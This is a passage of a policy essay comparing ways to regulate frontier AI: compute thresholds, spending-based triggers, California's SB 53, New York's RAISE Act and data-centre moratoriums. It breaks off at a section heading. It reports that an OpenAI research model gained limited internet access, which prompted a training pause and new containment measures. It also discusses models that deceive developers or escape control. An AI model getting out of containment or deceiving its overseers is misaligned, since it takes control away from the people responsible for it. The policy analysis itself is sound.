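- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against hackers.

The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it. That power matters for small but dangerous models, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given low priority to its criteria for using it.

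The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, and it can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the duties may still apply to a model kept in-house. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

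The EU's threshold applies to the model, whether the developer trained it at one site or 23, on its own chips or rented ones. The threshold would not apply if the same cluster were used to forecast the weather. The Act therefore treats a cluster as something that can produce a risky model, and uses FLOP to decide which models to examine.

### Reporting clusters and checking customers

The former US rules came closer to regulating clusters themselves. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about their plans, security and safety test results. It also covered any cluster that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had a sufficiently fast network. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this second rule applied to possessing the machines, whatever they were used for.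 President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

The US cluster rule covered sites that could complete a reportable training run in roughly a month. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them have a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP a second, the rule's threshold. At 40% of peak, they do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold for a training run, in about 29 days. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 15 times the capacity at which the cluster rule would have applied.

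A report of this kind shows a government what a site could train, but not what anyone is training there. It is most useful if it also names the user, since a register of owners would not have shown the Colossus 1 deal. Developers can also spread training over several sites, which weakens rules that apply only to large ones.

The order also called for US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Ansari describes Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's proposal that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% of peak, so a provider might issue the warning at 35 million, about half of that.

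Such checks would work well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent virtually all of their compute, but they would miss Google, which can train on its own chips. Each provider sees only its own customers' use, so somebody has to add up each customer's use across providers. The cloud companies that own shares in Anthropic would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be policing a customer whose success makes them money.

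Regulators also have trouble checking the numbers they receive. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK regimes all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves. Software that recognises AI training from its pattern of power use and network traffic was 95% accurate in tests. But suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so most of its alarms would be false. Researchers also have not systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

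Chips that counted their own operations would be more reliable, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough to be useful.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

The table gives the time that clusters of different sizes need to cross each line, again at 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

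| Cluster | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (former US order) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

A developer with a million H100s could cross the EU's compute threshold in a single working day. If the two-week notification deadline started only then, the Commission might not find out until up to two weeks after the crossing. The Act therefore starts the deadline as soon as the developer knows that it will cross the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, want developers to notify the Commission even earlier, when they commit resources to pretraining.

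The threshold measures the total compute used in a training run, so developers can't avoid it just by changing how long the run takes. A bigger problem is that the same amount of compute produces a different level of capability each year.

Compute is getting cheaper. If its price falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume in Meek Models, a training run that costs $14 million today will cost $2.6 million in five years. The EU's compute threshold will then apply to many companies it was meant to spare.

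Training methods also improve. If they improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, the same paper's rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 10²³ FLOP in four and a half years. The Commission begins to consider a model general-purpose at that level. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes too strict for some developers and too lax for others.

Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to examine each new generation of models, because those are the first to have new abilities, should raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. Erben and colleagues recommend moving it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate this tenfold increase would keep pace for only 20 months.

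A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower the compute threshold, and would soon have more developers than its staff could supervise. Lowering it makes sense only if the ability is still dangerous once it is common. Heim and Koessler note that the right threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself, which may improve in the meantime.

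The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary". The Commission had not done so by the end of July 2026, although Grok 4, a 2025 model, had used 50 times the threshold amount of compute.

### What counts as training compute

A legal threshold needs a method of counting, and there are two main ones. The first starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, as in the 29-day example. The second starts from the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token of text, so the total is roughly

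6 × parameters × tokens.

The second method is harder to apply when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, the base of the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation counts only the active parameters and gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

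Under the hardware method, a developer could double its FLOP in the same 29 days by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, without getting a model that is twice as good. An H100 can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers because each operation is simpler.

Developers also have to decide which calculations to count. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU counts pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens of training text. That puts the new model halfway to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP before its own training begins.

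Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe only pretraining compute, that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and at most about 14%, and that other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a total that included fine-tuning would need constant updating.

The third reason still holds, but the second has weakened because developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The model is above the threshold if the regulator counts both, but below it if the regulator follows Heim and Koessler and leaves out reinforcement learning. Leaving it out would also give developers a reason to shift compute to reinforcement learning.

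Recounting a model's training compute after every small change is impractical, but a regulator can set a minimum amount of added compute that triggers a recount. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

When a company distils a stronger model, the EU's guidelines also count the compute that went into the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company can easily count that compute if the original model is its own, but it may not know how much a competitor used.

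### A first filter or a poor proxy?

Heim and Koessler give the best-known defence of compute thresholds. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine. They think a developer's obligations should then depend mainly on tests of the model itself. Compute suits the first step because it is easy to calculate, available early, open to outside checks and difficult to reduce without making the model worse.

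A compute threshold greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models a year and a serious test for dangerous abilities costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $500 million, and many small developers couldn't pay. If a threshold limits testing to the 20 models that used the most compute, the total is $10 million, paid by companies that can afford it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same argument and adds that critics who would rather measure danger directly are proposing a much heavier burden on start-ups, perhaps without realising it.

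Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the main criticism in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that cites her paper, divides the case into three objections: capability depends on more than compute, risk depends on more than capability, and FLOP are a flawed unit. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) summarises Hooker's view as that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

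Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. Their reply answers the objection that compute can't measure risk, because a threshold used as a filter doesn't have to. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, regulators can correct the mistake because testing will show that the model is harmless.

It works less well against the charge of instability. Nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the error may go unnoticed. DeepSeek's model was comparable to OpenAI's latest, yet its pretraining took only a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning would have added to the total, but an outsider can't tell whether they added enough to cross the threshold. A model near the frontier could therefore fall below the threshold less than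 two years after the EU chose it, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek's model was dangerous.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, reject the focus on model size more generally. They compare large pickup trucks that careful drivers take through a city at 10 miles an hour with small Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. Because the Fiats are more dangerous, they argue, the law should be based on how people use a model and whether its training data suit that use. For example, a medical model trained on North American hospital records may do badly in a rural African clinic.

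They are right about such cases, and a compute threshold would do nothing to help that clinic's patients. But the law can regulate both use and size, as traffic law does. Everyone has to obey the speed limit, and drivers of very heavy lorries also need a special licence. The AI Act does much the same, with separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as policing and border control, whatever the size of the model. Regulating use also helps less against an ability that nobody has anticipated, or when a developer loses control of a model before anyone uses it.

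Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend choosing a measure that fits the worry. The law should count users if the worry is that too many people depend on one model, as the EU already does for online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users, and use the results of hacking tests if the worry is cyberattacks. Because those numbers are available only late, they would still allow compute as a first screen, as long as the law doesn't rely on it alone. Frazier and Reddie also accept compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and California's and New York's AI safety laws both use it to help determine whom they cover.

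The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests, but they still disagree about how many dangerous models a compute threshold will miss. That depends on what other checks catch models below the threshold. Transformer describes a clause in versions of the vetoed California bill that would also have covered any model as capable as those above the threshold. It calls the clause a fudge, since a developer can't be sure whether it applies. But an uncertain second check is better than none, which is also a reason for the Commission to finish its criteria for designating smaller models.

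### Regulating inference

No training threshold counts the extra compute a model uses when it works longer on a task. Ansari finds that none of the EU's rules, the former US order or the UK's voluntary code addresses this inference compute. In his illustration, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model uses much more compute at inference. By the rule of thumb Gundlach and colleagues adopted, each answer would then need about a hundred times as much compute, which someone with a single harmful task might still be willing to pay for.

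Transformer suggests adding inference to the total that the threshold covers, but that total would keep rising after release. A modest model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. If 500 million people each asked it for 1,000 tokens a day, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days from inference alone. The rule would then be detecting popularity, which may justify some duties but is easier to measure by counting users.

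Compute per task is closer to the actual concern, because it would reveal a customer who uses an enormous amount of inference on one problem. A cloud company could notice this from its billing records but could not tell from them whether the customer was designing a drug or a poison, so the rule would again need a second step in which someone investigates.

Ansari reviews 20 tools for governing inference, including identity checks, proof of which model is running and monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He concludes that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. These ratings depend partly on judgement, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five. The technology works mainly when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of the tools as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and most of them do little to constrain people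 who download a model and run it on their own computers.

Inference rules would also intrude on far more people. Checking a training run means asking a few large companies about their plans, while checking inference can mean examining what individuals ask a chatbot about their health, work or politics. If a government made cloud companies keep such records, it would give the firms that already own most of the world's AI compute a detailed view of how everyone else uses it.

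## Should the law regulate the organisations instead?

A compute threshold determines which models a regulator examines, while entity-based regulation determines which companies it examines. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to organisations based on a feature such as their annual spending on AI, and should cover everything risky they do. They would keep some rules about models and uses, but with a smaller role.

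### Risks that come from a company's conduct

Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples of how a developer could create serious risks that no test of its models would reveal. It might discover a much better training method and guard it so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire people without proper checks, and one of them might sabotage its internal safety systems. Or it might quietly abolish the internal procedure meant to prevent such failures.

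Some risks come from several models together. A developer's strongest model might be a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Each could look acceptable alone, but the stronger model could use the weaker one. A hundred small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large one, even if each is far below a compute threshold.

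Rules about how people use AI would miss many of these risks too. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can hardly be responsible for finding out, especially if it deceives them. Such rules can also cover more than expected. In 2025 Texas legislators considered a bill that would have required risk plans for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could have applied to an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

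Supporters of regulating the organisations compare AI developers to banks. The safety of a bank's products depends on how the bank is run, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. US law therefore places many duties on the bank as a whole, with the most on the largest banks. By contrast, it regulates drugs mostly one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and the manufacturer can do little to make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory.

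The comparison works well for a chatbot that a company runs itself and can change, monitor or withdraw at any time, but less well for an open-weight model. Once the weights are public, the developer has about as much control over them as a drug company has over a pill that someone has already bought, so a regulator has good reason to examine the model before release. Drug law also covers factories as well as products, and inspectors visit the factories because a dirty one can spoil a safe drug.

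### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access.

The amount of compute does not explain what went wrong. Two developers could train the same model with the same amount of compute, but only one might leave it a route to the internet. OpenAI responded by changing how it works. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and now requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before the model is released.

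The model's ability probably also mattered, because a weaker model might never have found the connection or used it. But OpenAI could have made the same mistake on 23 small sites, and a more careful operator might have avoided it on one giant site. The three comparisons therefore suggest that the problem lay with the operator, not the cluster. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late, because the problem arose during research.

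### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the wording as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a FLOP threshold.

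The main attraction of regulating organisations is that a regulator would not have to decide when a fine-tuned or combined model counts as a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models, and report big decisions in between.

A spending trigger also gives developers no reason to avoid safety tests. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid the law by not testing for them.

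Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the trigger to need fewer updates than a FLOP threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. They count five to ten such companies in the US. Recent history mostly supports them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all leading developers in both 2023 and 2026, though each replaced its models several times in between. The exception is xAI, which was founded in 2023 and was building Colossus 1 a year later. A law based only on the previous year's spending could have missed it at first, which is a good reason to include planned spending.

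However, spending is hard to measure. If a developer buys $3 billion worth of chips for research and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, it records $600 million a year and stays below the threshold. A developer that rents the same chips for $1.2 billion a year is above it. Many companies also use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so the cost has to be divided between the two uses. A legislature can settle these questions, but it would need accounting rules as detailed as the rules for counting FLOP.

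Outsiders would also struggle to check the answer. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, and cite an earlier AI policy in New York as an example. Listed companies publish audited accounts, but these rarely separate spending on general-purpose AI from other research. A regulator would need the power to inspect companies' books.

### Splitting the company

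A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year could try to escape the law by splitting its research between two subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic. Banking regulators look for common control, labour law treats closely linked businesses as one employer, and bankruptcy courts can merge the assets and debts of related companies. There are also so few frontier developers that it would be obvious if one suddenly split.

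The reply works when one owner controls all the parts, but less well when the companies are independent. One company could spend $600 million on pretraining and sell the model to a second, which spends $600 million on reinforcement learning. A third could then spend $600 million turning it into a team of agents. Together they would have spent $1.8 billion on one system, but they would have no common owner and none of them would be above the threshold. If the second company paid the first a fair price for the model, the law could count that payment as spending on AI development. That would solve much of the problem, but there would be no payment to count if the first company gave the weights away.

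### Dangerous models from small developers

A spending trigger covers the companies at the frontier, but it isn't tied to any particular level of danger. If hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve at the rates Gundlach and colleagues assume, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $65 million in two years and $1 million in five. Salaries would not fall as training costs do, and the rates may not last. Still, a company spending far less than the threshold could eventually build a model that only the largest developers can build now.

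Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because a small organisation can produce a hugely influential model, and they cite DeepSeek as an example. They add that a law based on employee numbers would exclude even OpenAI and Anthropic, and that general size measures would cover large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid covering those companies by counting only money spent on general-purpose AI, so a car maker with $100 billion in revenue and a small AI team would not qualify. However, DeepSeek could still fall below their threshold.

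A size threshold can miss an organisation that poses a serious risk, as happened in banking. Bommasani and colleagues note that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets receive extra scrutiny as systemically important. Silicon Valley Bank was below that threshold, with about $209 billion, when it collapsed in March 2023, yet the government considered the danger to other banks serious enough to guarantee all its deposits.

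Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a few companies were building them, a second entity-based law with a lower threshold might work, but not for long if the necessary methods kept spreading. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They argue that the largest developers would still need separate supervision, since new kinds of risk would usually appear at those companies first.

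This defence convincingly shows that an entity-based law can be worth having even if it misses some dangerous models, just as banking supervision is worth having even though it missed the danger at one bank. But such a law can't be the only one, and the case for a second check gets stronger each year as training gets cheaper.

### Large companies and start-ups

A high trigger spares start-ups the cost of complying with the law, which is one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reasons for choosing it. If compliance cost $15 million a year, mostly for safety staff, documents and lawyers, it would take half the budget of a start-up that spends $30 million on research. The share would be 1.5% for a developer at the $1 billion trigger and 0.15% for one spending $10 billion. A high trigger also lets a regulator with few technical experts concentrate on a few companies.

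However, among companies above the $1 billion threshold, the largest can most easily afford the fixed cost. A developer approaching the threshold has a reason to stay just below it. Large developers may also benefit from regulation if governments and cautious customers come to see supervision as a sign of quality.

A regulator that supervises only five to ten companies can get to know them well. It may also come to depend on them, because they employ most of the experts it might hire and hold most of the information it needs. Philosophers in the republican tradition would worry more about this dependence than about the cost of compliance. Independent auditors and published reports would help by letting outsiders see whether the regulator was doing its job.

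### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act combine a test of the model with a test of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it). Counting affiliates stops a developer from avoiding the revenue threshold by splitting its sales and research between companies.

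Every frontier developer has to publish basic information about a new model when it releases it and report critical safety incidents to the state. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. A large frontier developer must also:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- explain in the plan how it protects unreleased weights and handles risks from using its models internally, including a model that gets around oversight;
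- send the state a summary of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months;
- give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

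These duties cover more than any single model. The three-monthly summary closely fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, since it is due whether or not the company has released anything. The publication duty still depends on a model being "substantially modified", but the law leaves each large developer to explain in its plan how it decides when a change is big enough.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the amended act with SB 53.

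| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Test of the model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Extra test for large developers | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
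| Registration and fees | None | Large developers must register, name certain owners and help pay for the regulator |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None specific to frontier AI |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York has followed the banking model by putting its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened registration on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, with hiring still under way (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). It is unclear whether a few new officials can supervise the largest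 AI companies, but the fees should let the office grow.

Legislators in both states removed the strictest parts of their bills. New York's original act would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required an independent audit every year. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. California's legislators dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer, according to a state Assembly committee analysis. A state department will instead send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

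Developers write their own safety plans, and the state can penalise them for breaking their promises. This rewards a company for promising less. Publishing the plans limits this temptation, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare them, but it is a weaker protection than a minimum standard or an outside auditor.

The penalties are also small. Anthropic's original contract for SpaceX's clusters costs about $41 million a day, so California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 35 minutes of rent. A developer with $10 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of about $300 million under the EU's AI Act.

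SB 53 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report an event like the one that led to its pause. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count without any injury, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that gains limited internet access and hurts nobody could therefore fall outside both definitions. The duty to manage internal risks covers such events better, because the developer must have a procedure before anything goes wrong and summarise its assessments for the state. SB 53 does not specifically require either the pause or the shutdown system.

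### The federal challenge

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Cooley notes that both laws stay in force unless Congress or the courts act.

Illinois has also enacted such a law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from such an organisation suggests that the disagreement is now less about whether large developers should publish safety plans than about who should require them to.

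The main threat to state AI laws in Congress is a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

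If Congress passed the draft, it would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act and replace them with a national law for large developers. But nobody had formally introduced it by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California legislators opened their new session that month with more bills, including some on independent oversight of frontier developers and on self-improving AI.

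### Five companies

The table applies three tests to five invented companies. The FLOP threshold is 10²⁶, the spending trigger is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion, and the last column uses SB 53's two-part test.

| Company | FLOP threshold | Spending trigger | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large developer:** one model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $10 billion on AI research, $20 billion in revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, all duties |
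| **Small firm with a cheap but capable model:** 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $50 million on research, $20 million in revenue | No | No | No |
| **Cloud owner:** a gigawatt cluster and $100 billion in revenue, but no models of its own | No | Probably not | No |
| **Firm with many mid-sized models:** 20 models of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $2 billion on research, $5 billion in revenue | No | Yes | No |
| **Well-funded start-up:** one model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $1.5 billion on research, no revenue yet | Yes | Yes | Partly |

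A FLOP threshold can miss the firm with 20 mid-sized models. The firm uses 10²⁷ FLOP in total, twice the training compute of Grok 4, but no single model reaches the threshold. At the rental price in the earlier example, each model needs about $70 million of compute. The firm may have as many secrets to guard and as many employees to vet as the large developer, and it could run its models as a team. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover each of its models, so the gap depends partly on where the threshold is set.

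Under SB 53, the start-up would have to publish basic information and report incidents. Despite its spending, it would not need a safety plan or have to submit summaries of internal risk, because it has no revenue. The law's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. But a company with $1.5 billion and no customers can train a dangerous model as well as one with many customers. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, and a revenue test protects young companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build.

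A law that applied to any company meeting *either* the FLOP threshold or the spending trigger would cover the large developer, the start-up and the firm with many models. SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies that meet both tests, so only the large developer has them. The either-or version would raise costs for the added companies but leave fewer ways to avoid the law.

No combination of these tests covers the small firm. New York's original act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, but the firm would still have spent too little to meet the act's spending test. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation. A capability clause like the one in some versions of the vetoed California bill could cover the firm if regulators had enough test results to apply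 it.

### The owner or the tenant?

When one company owns a cluster and another trains models on it, SB 53 imposes duties on the company training the models. Anthropic therefore has these duties for any frontier model it trains at Colossus 1. SpaceX has none as the cluster's owner, though it may have some as a developer through its own AI business.

A spending trigger would usually have the same result, because the tenant's rent for research compute counts as its spending on AI. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any activity "intended to develop or train" an advanced model. A court might have to decide whether that includes building a cluster to one developer's specifications, so the cloud owner's entry in the table is only "probably not". A legislature could avoid the dispute by stating whether the law covers landlords.

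*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by another law firm, Steptoe, reads SB 53's "affiliates" as potentially including major investors. The definition depends on control, so a minority shareholder would ordinarily not count. If Amazon did count as an affiliate of a small developer, its revenue would help make that developer "large", but the duties would still belong to the developer. If an investor controlled the start-up in the table, the investor's revenue would bring the start-up under the whole law.

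Putting most duties on the tenant makes sense because it decides what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. But the tenant can't fulfil every duty alone. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, while the guards and technicians with access to the machines may work for the landlord. The developer can demand vetting and security in its contract, but during a chip shortage, a landlord that can easily find another tenant may refuse to pay for expensive precautions.

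Shutting down a dangerous run raises a similar problem. The tenant understands what its models are doing and can stop a job through software, while the landlord can cut the power but may not know when it should. Musk's reserved right to "reclaim the compute" lets SpaceX interrupt Anthropic's work but puts it under no public duty to use that right well.

Ball and Ramakrishnan briefly acknowledge that a developer may delegate control of its systems to other companies. To cover this, a law could give companies that rent clusters to developers a few direct duties, such as vetting staff who can reach the machines, reporting break-ins and agreeing an emergency shutdown procedure with the developer. They could do this without seeing the developer's data or judging its models. The same duties would apply equally well to ten small clusters if a frontier developer trained on them.

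The state laws cover a narrow range of catastrophes, so even an owner that also trains models could obey them while raising a town's electricity bills or denying chips to a rival. Utility regulators and competition authorities already supervise companies to prevent such harms. Opponents of a particular site usually want to stop anyone from building it.

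## Should construction of large clusters be paused or capped?

In July 2026 New York became the first US state to freeze permits for very large new data centres, four months after two members of Congress proposed a national halt. New York wants time to protect its grid, its water and the towns near each site, while the sponsors of the national bill want to slow AI itself. Both measures are called moratoriums, but a halt that suits one aim can do very little for the other.

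### Halts that protect places and grids

On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which freezes state environmental permits for building or expanding data centres that use, or could use, at least 50 MW. The freeze exempts applications that officials had already judged complete. The order does not affect local permits, according to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*. The freeze lasts until the state's Department of Public Service submits a study of environmental effects. Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, reports that officials have up to a year to submit it, so a late study could presumably mean a longer freeze.

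The order also directs officials to work on the rules that will follow. One idea is a fund that would make data centres pay for grid improvements in advance and insure other customers against cancelled projects. That would help when a cluster closes before its power plants are paid off.

New York's grid operator had requests for nearly 12 GW of data-centre demand in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025 (Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*). The state's moratorium probably stopped far less than 12 GW. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted projects at $10 billion, whereas 12 GW would cost up to about $500 billion at the price per gigawatt of Oracle's campus in Saline. Most of the requests were therefore probably speculative or at an early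 stage.

The state legislature had passed its own 12-month freeze in June, as Dalban reported in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul's office thought the bill needed more work. In early December, lawmakers who considered the order too weak were still urging her to sign stricter legislation, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026).

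Maine nearly imposed a statewide moratorium before New York. Its legislators approved an 18-month pause on new data centres above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because they would not exempt one project in the town of Jay. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that Jay had struggled since its mill closed. After the veto, Maine abolished its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

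Most halts are local. More than 100 communities had adopted one by March, before the November ballot measures. San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centres, by removing them from the uses allowed under its zoning laws, and was immediately threatened with a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Even Loudoun County, Virginia, which receives large tax revenue from data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD.

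### What Texas did

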